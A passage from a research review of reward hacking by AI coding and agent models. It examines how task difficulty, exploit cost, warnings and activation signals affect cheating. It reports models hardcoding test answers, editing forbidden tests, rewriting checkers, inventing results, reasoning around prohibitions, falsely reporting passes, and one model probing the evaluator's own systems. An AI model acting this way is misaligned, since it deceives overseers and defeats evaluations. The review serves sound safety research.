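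### Too hard compared with unfair

Gabor and colleagues found some impossible or nearly impossible problems by accident. They classed nine of their 154 programming problems as ambiguous, either because the grader accepts only one of several valid answers or because a test breaks the problem's rules. The three coding agents hardcoded test answers much more often on these nine than on the 145 sound problems.

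| Agent | Hardcoded answers, ambiguous problems | Hardcoded answers, sound problems | Honest failures, sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 4 of 9 | 1 of 145 | 31 of 145 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 of 9 | 3 of 145 | 51 of 145 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 of 9 | 0 of 145 | 54 of 145 |

For Codex the difference is between 44.4% and 0.7%, but there are only nine ambiguous problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the 44.4% runs from about 14% to 79%. Gabor and colleagues identified two of the nine while reviewing runs by hand. They concentrated on runs flagged as possible hacks, so they may have been more likely to find problems that agents had hacked. Not all nine problems are strictly impossible, either. Sometimes the expected answer follows an unstated rule, such as coming first in alphabetical order, and each agent passed at least one of the nine without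 hacking.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the cost argument. Codex honestly failed 31 sound problems, even though the tests and their answers were in its workspace and would have been easy to hardcode. In nearly all of these runs, the program was still failing tests that Codex could see, so it had good reason to know that it hadn't succeeded. Among the problems it didn't solve properly, Codex hardcoded answers on only one of the 33 sound ones, compared with four of the seven ambiguous ones.

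If hacking depended only on whether an exploit was more likely to pass than honest work, Codex should have hacked most of those 33 problems. It may not have done so because it reached the ten-minute time limit before concluding that it couldn't solve the problem, a possibility Gabor and colleagues raise. Another possibility is that training makes models reluctant to fake an answer to a fair problem but less reluctant to get around an unfair grader. Under the cost rule, a faulty test would then both lower the honest pass rate to zero and reduce the exploit's cost.

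Newer models show an even larger gap between the two benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on both. The four models hacked 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* problems. Since the models were the same, the gap must come from the tasks, which differ in two ways: most *EvilGenie* problems are sound, and these newer models can probably solve many of them.

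The ranking of the models also changed between benchmarks. Among these four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the command-line tasks and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. Reading a leaked solution and satisfying a contradictory test are evidently different habits, so a model's hacking rate on impossible tasks may poorly predict its behavior on tasks that are only very hard.

### Reading a wrong test as an instruction

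A more basic objection to using impossible tasks is that a model that makes its program return the "wrong" value to pass a test may think it is doing what the user wants. People who give a programmer tests usually want them to pass, and a test that contradicts the written specification might reflect a later decision. High cheating rates would then show how models resolve conflicting instructions, and would be weak evidence about whether they cheat when honest work is hard.

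Gabor and colleagues also point out that many of the hacks recorded in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a faulty test, which they consider arguably desirable even though the instructions forbade it. A good programmer who found an incorrect test might well fix it and say so, but the cheating rate does not distinguish this from fixing it quietly.

Zhong and colleagues' own comparisons give the objection some support. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest sets of instructions, one of which explicitly asked them to pass all the tests. Under the strictest instructions, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. GPT-5 apparently prioritized passing the tests unless instructed otherwise.

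On SWE-bench the objection is less convincing. Strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks only from 66% to 54%. Conflicting tests also make a poor instruction, because normally no single behaviour can satisfy both. To pass, a program has to give different answers to the same question, or the agent has to interfere with the tests. Editing the tests, which the instructions expressly prohibited, accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on these tasks. A model might have edited a test to correct an apparent mistake, but it could not have been following that test as an instruction.

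How often a model cheats also seems to depend on what the exploit involves. With tools available, GPT-5 cheated on around 0% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems in *ImpossibleBench*, and Claude Sonnet 4 on around 5%. On the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, also from LiveCodeBench, they hardcoded answers 44% and 33% of the time, respectively. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more willing to hardcode one of several valid answers than a plainly false one. However, the two experiments also used different instructions, and the strict warning in *ImpossibleBench* could account for much of the gap.

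### Two results that point the other way

In two studies, models appeared to hack less when genuine solutions were harder or unavailable.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained small open models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could also cheat by changing the puzzle or the program that checked their answers. Khalifa and colleagues then tested three trained models on two sets of programming problems: HumanEval, which consists of short Python exercises, and a harder set from LeetCode. All three hacked less on the harder set. The rate fell from 41% on HumanEval to 10% on LeetCode for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 38% to 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 10% for Qwen3-8B.

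These rates count hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests (at most three per problem). This would normally make hacking look more common on hard problems. Suppose a model produces 41 hacks and 59 honest passes on the easier set. If harder problems halve the honest passes to about 30 and leave the hacks unchanged, the hack rate rises from 41% to 58%. The rate falls only if passing hacks drop by a larger proportion than honest passes.

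Khalifa and colleagues think the harder problems made hacks harder to carry out, which would meet the condition for a peak. But most of the hacks they found on these problems hardcoded the visible answers, and copying three answers shouldn't be much harder for a difficult problem than for an easy one. Part of the fall may come from genuine attempts that have bugs but pass the three tests by luck, since these count as passes that aren't hacks. If this happens more often on LeetCode, it lowers the hack rate there without any change in how often the model cheats. The LeetCode problems may also resemble the training puzzle less.

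The same study contains a little evidence for the usual direction. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions to the number puzzle. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated, and about 1.2% of the solutions that passed were hacks.

One example from a model trained on these solutions also shows that the model's estimate of a task's difficulty is what counts. The puzzle was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had tried the simple combinations without success, then replaced the checker with one that accepts anything. But the puzzle can be solved with 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. A model that wrongly judges a task impossible has as much reason to use an exploit as it would if the task really were impossible. However, this model had already learned to hack almost every puzzle, so it may have given its reason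 merely out of habit.

The other contrary result is the 16.3% hack rate on one *BAITBENCH* task, compared with 57.1% across all three. That task has no pattern to learn because each label is the result of a coin flip, so nobody can expect to predict more than 50% of the labels correctly without cheating. Unlike the impossible programming tasks, it had no pass mark. The agents had to get the highest score they could, but a submission that scored 50% didn't fail. The agents therefore had less reason to cheat than a model facing a test that it can't pass.

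The lenient judging rule probably lowers the figure too. It could excuse an agent that had read the hidden answers only if, among other conditions, the submission did no better than chance on new data. On a coin-flip task, almost every submission will meet that condition. The rule was evidently hard to apply. One judge found hacking in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%, and they agreed much less than on the other tasks.

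*BAITBENCH* also has a result that supports the cost argument. The overall hack rate across its three tasks fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. The paper attributes this to larger datasets making the honest pattern easier to learn. The rate did not fall in the task where agents could look up answers for people or devices they had already seen, perhaps because the shortcut there was still the easiest way to get a high score.

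However, more data can make an exploit less rewarding. On the coin-flip task, where there is nothing to learn, an agent can still try many random models and keep the one with the best public score. Luck typically moves that score by about 11 percentage points when the dataset has 100 rows, 20 of them in the public test, but by only about a third of a point when it has 100,000 rows, 20,000 of them in the public test. A larger dataset therefore removes most of the gain from this kind of selection, though it doesn't help honest work.

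### Rise, plateau or peak

Most of the evidence suggests that hack rates rise as tasks get harder. This happened on office-style computer tasks, games and command-line tasks, and the Wordle results suggest that longer runs are not the only reason. The pattern is much less certain once tasks are beyond a model's ability, because no study has yet tracked the same exploits from easy tasks, through tasks where honest attempts sometimes succeed, to tasks where they never do.

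The high hacking rates on *ImpossibleBench* are the best argument for a plateau. Several models hacked at least half the time when no honest solution could pass, which should be rare if hacking faded as tasks became hopeless. But those tasks are hopeless because their tests are wrong. Codex's 31 honest failures show that a model can also fail a fair problem without using an available exploit. That is compatible with a low plateau, whose height depends on the model's tendency to avoid exploits and on whether it has an acceptable way to stop.

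The case for a peak in the hack rate is weaker. The LeetCode result comes closest to showing one, but it compares two different sets of problems, and programs that pass by luck can distort its measure. In *BAITBENCH*, the low rate depends partly on the judges' instructions. Gui's clustering would be good evidence if the sample included enough tasks that models always fail.

On present evidence, hacking more likely rises and then plateaus as genuine solutions get harder than peaks and falls, though the plateau is still largely an inference. Roth and colleagues' command-line benchmark could test this better with little extra work, because all its runs are public. Its hard group combines tasks that models solved slowly with tasks that no model solved. If agents hacked the unsolved tasks as often as the slow ones, that would favour a plateau, and if they hacked them less, a peak.

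## What makes an exploit cheap or expensive

The experiments on harder tasks mostly kept the exploits the same and made honest work take more effort. Researchers have also tried the reverse, keeping the task the same and making the exploit harder to find, harder to use or more clearly forbidden. If the cost argument is right, each of these changes should reduce hacking, and on the whole they did. But the size of the effect varies widely between the parts of exploit cost. One extra step in finding a flaw can stop a model from hacking at all, while a dramatic threat in the prompt can have almost no effect.

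### Finding the flaw

One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied only how well the exploit was hidden in a game of Wordle. The only exploit was a file containing the secret word. At level 0, the file was in the model's home folder and the instructions said where to find it. At level 1, it was in the same folder among some decoys, and the model had to list the folder to discover it. Levels 2 and 3 put it one and two folders down, level 4 added more decoys, and level 5 encrypted it and kept the key somewhere else. Five models played 30 runs at each level.

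Hack rates fell steadily as the file became harder to find. The exceptions were Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, which hacked in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

Effort can't explain that drop, because listing a folder takes one command and the instructions said that looking through files didn't use up any guesses. Perhaps the two models never looked. They may also have taken the announcement at level 0 as permission, in which case their 100% shows only that they will use an answer someone offers them. Assumed permission can't explain the other three models' decline from level 1 onwards, because nobody told them about the file at those levels.

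The benchmark's wider results also suggest that how often models use an exploit depends heavily on how easy it is to find. Across twelve models, the average hack rate was 12.7% for hidden answer files and 34.8% for bugs in a game's code, even though reading the answer was the more reliable way to win. A model has a legitimate reason to read a game's source code, and may notice a bug while doing so. The comparison is loose, since the two rates come from different sets of games and a weak player can trigger a bug by accident.

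### Turning a flaw into a score

Some of the planted bugs clearly raised win rates, while others made little difference, and models sometimes didn't seem to understand how to use a bug to win. The bug in the 15-Puzzle, for example, let a player swap any two neighbouring tiles. That makes the puzzle much easier, but the player still has to work out which swaps to make and in what order, whereas a player with a file containing the answer doesn't have to work anything out.

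The two-player games separate finding an exploit from using it more clearly. The researchers put two files in the same folder. One contained the opponent's private instructions, and the other let the model insert text into what the opponent would see. On average, models read the first in 17.5% of runs and wrote to the second in only 3.8%. Both files were about equally easy to find, so something else must explain the gap. The second file's use may be less obvious, or models may be less willing to manipulate an opponent than to read its instructions. Models can also open a file out of curiosity.

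Even a model that is trying to cheat often fails. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways of passing the checks on command-line tasks without doing the work. In 6,289 runs on the final dataset of 331 tasks with confirmed exploits, the models hacked 58% of the time, solved the task properly 19% of the time and earned nothing in the remaining 23%. This suggests that *q* in the decision rule is well below 1 for many real exploits.

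Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of its runs, despite the instruction to cheat, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have found a proper solution easier, or it may have been reluctant to follow the instruction, and the totals don't show which.

### Hardening the task

Thaman's benchmark gives the best evidence of what ordinary precautions achieve, because its standard set-up copies common practice and contains no planted flaws. Thaman tested four precautions separately and then together.

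| Change to the environment | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader files and strict checking of the output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The measures make exploits harder in different ways. Removing files leaves less for the model to find, and verifying each step makes a forged result less likely to pass. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original hacking rate of 6.5%, so some hacks must have been preventable by more than one measure. If the measures had acted independently, the four together would have left a rate of about 1.3%, but the actual rate was 0.8%. One possible reason is that a model blocked from one exploit sometimes switches to another, which makes each measure look weaker alone than it is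 in combination. The difference is small, though, and could be chance.

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. This is probably partly because the models did the work honestly once the exploits were gone, as o3 did with the log search. But Thaman also judged success by recomputing the correct results, so many exploits had never counted as successes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, once invented plausible accuracy figures for a model it hadn't trained and submitted an empty file in its place. Blocking that exploit doesn't lower the success rate, whether or not the model then does the work.

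A determined attacker is harder to stop because it can look for new exploits after the known ones are patched. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor on top of Claude Code to find exploits in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and had a second agent patch them. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the auditor found new ones when it tried again. By then, the number of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds of patching on those four brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

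The other benchmarks had weaknesses in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, so patching one exploit leaves others open. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening because evaluations of stronger models have to become more complex, and those models may find subtler flaws in them.

### Prohibitions, threats and reluctance

Telling a model not to cheat takes much less work than rebuilding the grader. Roth and colleagues ran their 89 command-line tasks under five versions of the instructions that were identical except for one added warning. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened the planted solution or tests.

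| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning about a leak | "No solution or test files" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

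For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved hacking, and a specific one nearly ended it. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers usually don't know which flaws their tasks contain and so can't warn against them specifically.

None of these instructions threatened a punishment, so the fall must come from either greater reluctance or a clearer idea of what the task allows. I suspect clarity accounts for much of it.

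The note in the planted folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them. On one task with no added warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That looks more like misjudging the rules than weak resistance to breaking them.

Gemini's higher rate under a general warning (52 of 87 runs, against 41 of 86 without one) could be chance. It could also be a side effect of the warning, which mentions that the environment may contain a vulnerability. Such a warning can make a model more reluctant to cheat but also make it aware that there may be something to exploit.

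Narrow prohibitions also leave loopholes. GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder, but it ran the files inside and reasoned that running them was not reading them. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) likewise concluded that a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Raising the stakes barely changed how often models hacked in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less. Some prompts included promises of rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and others included a warning that the model would be replaced if it lost. Under the decision rule, higher stakes should have increased hacking, because a fixed penalty or reluctance matters less when the prize is larger. Perhaps the threats had little effect because nothing in the game backed them up.

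A larger study combined a threat with a prohibition. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and on 18.6% when told to solve the puzzles legitimately. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which announced monitoring and automatic failure and listed the banned actions in more detail. Because these instructions changed both the threat and the list, the result doesn't show how much the threat contributed. A cleaner test of threats is the surveillance announcement that more than halved Kimi K3's cheating but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

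The puzzle results also suggest how often models cheat on tasks they could have solved. Between the loosest and the strictest instructions, passes obtained by cheating fell from 78 to 11, while honest passes rose from 132 to 174, or roughly two new honest passes for every three dishonest ones that disappeared. The ratio is approximate because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, but many of these exploits seem to have saved effort rather than turned a failure into a pass.

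Individual models responded very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65.2% of tasks to none, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4%. Looking up published solutions became much rarer, but searching the test environment for answers did not. This pattern would be expected if a prohibition raises the cost of some exploits more than others.

Trained reluctance is the hardest part to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually compare how different models behave when given the same tasks and exploits. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often (88.5% and 87.9%), so ability is unlikely to explain why o3 hacked 11.8% of the time and Opus never did.

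DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are a closer pair because they share an architecture and initial training. V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, rarely hacked, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, hacked more than any other model Thaman tested. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero better at noticing exploits as well as less reluctant to use them.

### How ability changes the cost

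A model that can't carry out an exploit has no reason to try it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* therefore predicts that the rate of a difficult hack will jump once models can carry it out. The post leaves open what happens as their ability grows further.

In the earlier worked example, effort, penalty and reluctance together reduced the value of an exploit by 0.45. If a weak model can make the exploit work only 20% of the time, its value is −0.25, and giving up is better. At 90% its value is 0.45, and going from 90% to certainty adds only another 0.10. Most of the change happens over a limited range of ability. After that, the exploit has little room to improve, while the model's genuine solutions to hard tasks may still have a lot.

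This holds for each exploit separately. A stronger model will also be able to use exploits that were previously beyond it, each with its own threshold. Greater ability could also lower the expected penalty for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, though this is a concern about the future, not a measured trend.

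AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested on its security tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI attributes much of the variation between models to how developers trained them. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between capability and cheating.

These results don't count against the threshold view, because looking up a published solution is easy and almost every model in both studies could probably already do it. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in the larger study that never attempted to cheat, also solved none of the puzzles under the loosest instructions. That fits a threshold, but a single model is very weak evidence. A proper test would need an exploit that some of the models can't carry out.

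Current models can readily find flaws when asked. The auditor built by Wang, Li and colleagues found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Unlike a model in the middle of a task, it read the benchmark's code first and worked from a list of common flaws. But its exploits could use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. The result is therefore better evidence of how easy the exploits are to carry out than of how often a model would come across them.

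Bercovich and colleagues had their models work from inside each task, which is closer to an ordinary agent's starting position. They confirmed exploits in 331 of 1,860 tasks, with rates between 12.9% and 24.0% depending on the source. Their models were also told to look for exploits, and the search took more than 40,000 trials.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found critical issues in over a quarter of the tasks it evaluated from 168 benchmarks. These included ambiguous instructions and wrong reference answers, which often make honest work fail rather than make cheating easier. Removing the affected tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. A careless benchmark can therefore favour hacking both by making exploits easier and by making honest solutions harder.

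In security work, solving a task and exploiting its test environment take almost the same skills. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) observes that an agent designed to find vulnerabilities in software can also find them in its own test environment, and that breaking the environment may be easier than doing the intended task. As agents improve at such tasks, there is no obvious reason to expect genuine solutions to get easier faster than exploits do.

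### Whether harder tasks have costlier exploits

An exploit can take the same effort on an easy task and a hard one. If a grader accepts any result the agent reports, faking a compiler is no harder than faking a typo fix. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the exploits behind their near-perfect scores mostly relied on flaws of this kind, in the design of the whole benchmark. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task.

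When many tasks share a flaw, the effort of finding it can also be spread over all of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If finding a flaw in its grader takes as much effort as ten honest solutions, the effort per task is a fiftieth of an honest solution. A model saves this effort only if it carries the discovery from one task to the next, as it can in training. In an evaluation where every run starts afresh, the model has to find the flaw each time.

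Terminal-Bench, the set of 89 command-line tasks that Roth and colleagues also adapted, can look almost completely exploitable or mostly sound, depending on whether an agent finds a weakness in the set-up its tasks share. Wang, Li and colleagues' auditor could exploit nearly all of the tasks through that weakness. Bercovich and colleagues used exploits specific to individual tasks and confirmed them in only 14 of the 89.

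METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that exploits remain available on long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A difference that large would be hard to explain unless the model often cheated on long tasks it would otherwise have failed.

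Other exploits work on only one task. The most common kind in *Terminal Wrench* was a program that passed every test but contained no meaningful logic. How hard such a program is to write depends on how thorough the tests are. A very hard task with three shallow tests may be easier to fake than a simple one with a hundred good tests. Harder tasks take more effort to fake only if they also come with better checks or require more material to fake. Even then, the effort may grow slowly. In Tower of Hanoi, exploiting the planted bug took more moves on larger puzzles, but the length of the legal solution grew far faster.

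Difficulty can also make a task easier to exploit. A large task usually involves more files and tools, so there are more places where something can go wrong. Hard work is also often hard to check, which lowers the chance of getting caught. This is why AISI is particularly concerned about cheating in fields such as safety research.

A model may still attempt an exploit that takes a lot of work when it can't solve the task honestly. AISI once misconfigured a security task, which made it impossible to solve. The model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. This took far more work than copying an answer from a file.

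## When in a run models turn to the exploit

The decision rule describes a model as if it compared its options. Real models may do something like this as they work, trying a genuine solution first and switching to an exploit when the attempt goes badly. In that case, exploits should mostly follow failed genuine attempts. Models may also have picked up a habit in training of trying an exploit whenever they see one, and then exploits could come before any genuine attempt.

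### Early and late exploits

In the runs that Gui examined, models usually started with an honest attempt and searched the project history for a leaked fix once that attempt stalled. Gui gives no timing figures, though, and in one of the two runs described in detail, the model looked for an existing fix first. GLM-5.3-Flash had to repair a video decoder, recalled that the public version of the program already contained a fix, and tried to download it. The model worked out the repair itself only after the sandbox blocked the download and it found nothing useful in the project history.

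In two larger collections of runs, exploits came fairly late. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) labelled 314 reward-hacking runs from three agent benchmarks. Agents began looking around early, but the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success at 76%. Some of these exploits were elicited rather than spontaneous, and an agent whose instructions invite cheating doesn't need to fail at the task before trying an exploit.

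Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, timed only spontaneous hacks, although they also tested agents that had permission to cheat. In 51 runs, they identified the first step at which the agent showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. The median such step came 71% of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 came in the final third. If agents had the same small chance of turning to an exploit at every step, only about 17 would have come in the final third.

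Still, a late exploit doesn't have to follow a failure. A successful exploit often ends the run, which makes it look late. If an agent cheats at step 7 and submits at step 10, the exploit comes 70% of the way through, even if honest work would have taken 40 steps. Some exploits also can't happen early. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself, which it could do only once it had something to grade. Huang and colleagues linked 27 of the 51 turning points to something the agent had just seen, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule, and the other 24 to the agent's own reasoning. So many of these agents may have turned to the exploit because they had found it, whether or not honest work was going badly.

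Roth and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their command-line tasks, where half of the first hacks under the general warning came in the first quarter of the run. Part of the difference is probably due to what each study timed. Roth and colleagues' monitor recorded a hack as soon as an agent opened a planted file, which many agents could do while looking around, whereas *BenchShield* treats looking around and attempting the exploit as separate events. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accounts for nearly half of the hacked runs under the general warning, so the early timing may largely reflect one model.

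### Forecasting a hard task

An early hack can still come from comparing the effort of the exploit with that of the genuine solution, if the model can tell from the start that the task will be hard. The model that had only two guesses at Wordle didn't need to lose before it looked for a bug. One of the models in Thaman's benchmark checked a metadata folder first because this would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". It made that estimate from the size of the files, before doing the work.

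A model can also forecast partway through a run how long its approach will take. Claude Opus 5 had to crack the password of an encrypted archive and worked out that its current method would take hours. It then opened the reference solution to see which method the solution used. The instructions had warned it not to exploit any information leak, but it reasoned that copying the method was different from copying the answer.

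These examples show that models sometimes forecast, but not how often forecasts explain early hacks. If they usually do, early hacks should be concentrated on tasks that look hard, whereas a habit that ignores difficulty would produce them about equally on easy and hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found both early hacks and more hacking on harder tasks, but these could come from different runs. Agents might peek early at the same rate on all tasks, then hack again more often late in the hard ones, when they are stuck. The public traces could be used to test this directly by comparing how often agents hack within their first ten commands on easy and hard tasks. A fixed number of commands is better than a fraction of the run because agents have much more time to fail in the first quarter of a long run than in the first quarter of a short one.

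### A signal that the task is going badly

*Breaking Bad*, a November 2026 study, used a signal from inside the model for how badly a task is going. The signal is computed from activations, the numbers a language model uses to represent the text it is processing. The researchers had models write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but the instructions prohibited saying so directly or using emotional words. None of the stories involved cheating. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of story gives a direction, and the signal measures how strongly the model's current activations point in that direction.

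As a check, the researchers told the models that a fix had failed the tests *N* times and that the test run had taken *M* seconds. The signal rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten, but it did not follow this pattern with the number of seconds.

They then compared three groups of runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open model: 48 in which it cheated on impossible programming tasks, 48 in which it didn't cheat on such tasks, and 20 on solvable versions. In the runs with cheating, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the impossible runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over a matched period. Both groups faced impossible tasks, so difficulty alone can't account for the gap. After cheating, the signal fell to about the level of the solvable tasks, while in the other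 failing runs it stayed high. However, 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which the other runs cheated.

A rise in the signal before a hack could be a side effect of a model already moving towards cheating, so the researchers changed the signal directly by adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it as the model worked. A moderate subtraction cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, and adding the same amount raised it from 41% to 87% on another. A random direction had no effect.

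At these moderate strengths, the model always recognised that no honest fix could pass the tests, whether or not it went on to cheat. With the signal reduced, it kept submitting honest fixes anyway, often until it ran out of submissions. Its estimate of the honest pass rate was apparently near zero throughout, so the signal can't have worked by changing that estimate. In terms of the decision rule, the signal seems more likely to have changed the model's reluctance to cheat or its willingness to keep trying. The researchers also split the direction into an emotional part and a part more closely related to the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the other part cut it only to 70%.

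Stronger subtraction ended the cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. The cheating stopped because the model no longer detected the failures that would lead it to cheat, which also made it of little use.

It is uncertain how much ordinary hacking this explains. The moderate changes to the signal were about ten times larger than its natural rise before a hack, and the results were weaker in two other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the impossible tasks. On a business task where Gemma-4-31B could copy a competitor's work, most of the runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection, and changing the signal made no difference. The task's instructions did not make clear whether copying was allowed.

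Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. In one run, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method could. The "desperate" signal rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for the tests, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Across similar tasks, strengthening this signal increased reward hacking, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. These results don't show that Claude feels desperate. Anthropic also found that the signals mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood, so a rising signal doesn't necessarily mean that pressure is building up inside the model.

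### Habits

The best-known evidence that hacking becomes a habit comes from ten-game runs of Wordle in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Three models each played 20 runs, with memory of their earlier games and access to a hidden file containing the secret word. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before their first hack. After that they almost always hacked again, a pattern the researchers call "addictive".

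But a model that chose whichever approach took less effort would also repeat the hack, because finding the file takes some exploration the first time and reading it afterward takes only a command or two. The comparison also mixes models that hack readily with models that rarely do. A run with one hack is more likely to come from a model that hacks readily, so a second hack would be more likely than average even if the first had no influence. A better test would make the later games trivially easy. If a model still opened the file, that would be much stronger evidence of habit.

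Gui argues that searching for leaked fixes is a shortcut that models learned from training tasks that did leak them. Gui's environment contained no leaked fix, yet different models ran similar sequences of commands to look for one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project at an older version and might have left the later fix in the copy. It checked the history, deleted versions, the network, temporary folders and stored software packages before doing the task. Claude Opus 4.8 ran almost no such searches in the same environment. This difference between models fits Gui's view that training matters, but it doesn't show which training tasks were responsible.

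However, a model can't predict for certain that a search will fail. If running a few commands is equivalent to losing 0.02 of a pass, a search is worth trying whenever its chance of turning a failure into a pass is above 2%, ignoring any penalty or reluctance. A simple habit of searching also doesn't explain why the searches were rare on easy tasks.

Judging from Gui's traces, the most likely explanation combines the two, with models having learned to look for a leaked answer when they get stuck. The model doesn't have to work out each time whether cheating is worthwhile, but whether it looks for a leaked answer still depends on how hard the task is. *We need to RL less* suggests how such a habit could form. If models train mostly on tasks they usually fail, much of their training happens in the state that Anthropic links to desperation, and they would learn to hack in that state. This is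 a conjecture, and nobody has traced a particular habit to such training.

### Work that a model can't check

A model that fails repeatedly can tell that honest work is going badly, but some work gives no such feedback. Thaman attributes the jump in hack rates at five-step chains to this lack of feedback. In one family of tasks, the fifth step tests a trained model on hidden data. In another, a program has to stay within a memory limit, but only the grader measures its memory use. The jump appears in all four families, so a peculiarity of one task is unlikely to be the cause.

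Genuine-solution cost should include a model's uncertainty about whether its solution is right. Suppose each honest attempt has a 40% chance of being right and takes effort worth 0.05 of a pass. A model that can check its work keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes 2.5 attempts on average, so honest work is worth 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. A model that can't check its work submits its first attempt, which is worth 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. An exploit worth 0.45 is therefore worse than honest work for the first model but better for the second, even though each attempt is equally hard for both and the second model does less work in total.

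The exploit may be uncertain too, since invented results are no more likely than honest mistakes to pass a check against hidden data. The hidden step should therefore encourage hacking only if the model expects its exploit to pass. Thaman's smaller tasks, which chain simple jobs such as validating dates and counting functions, also showed more hacking as they got longer, with an average rate of 2.3% at five steps against 8.1% for the main tasks. These jobs have no obvious equivalent of the hidden fifth step, so if their rates also jump at five, the hidden check can't be the whole explanation.

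### The reasons models give

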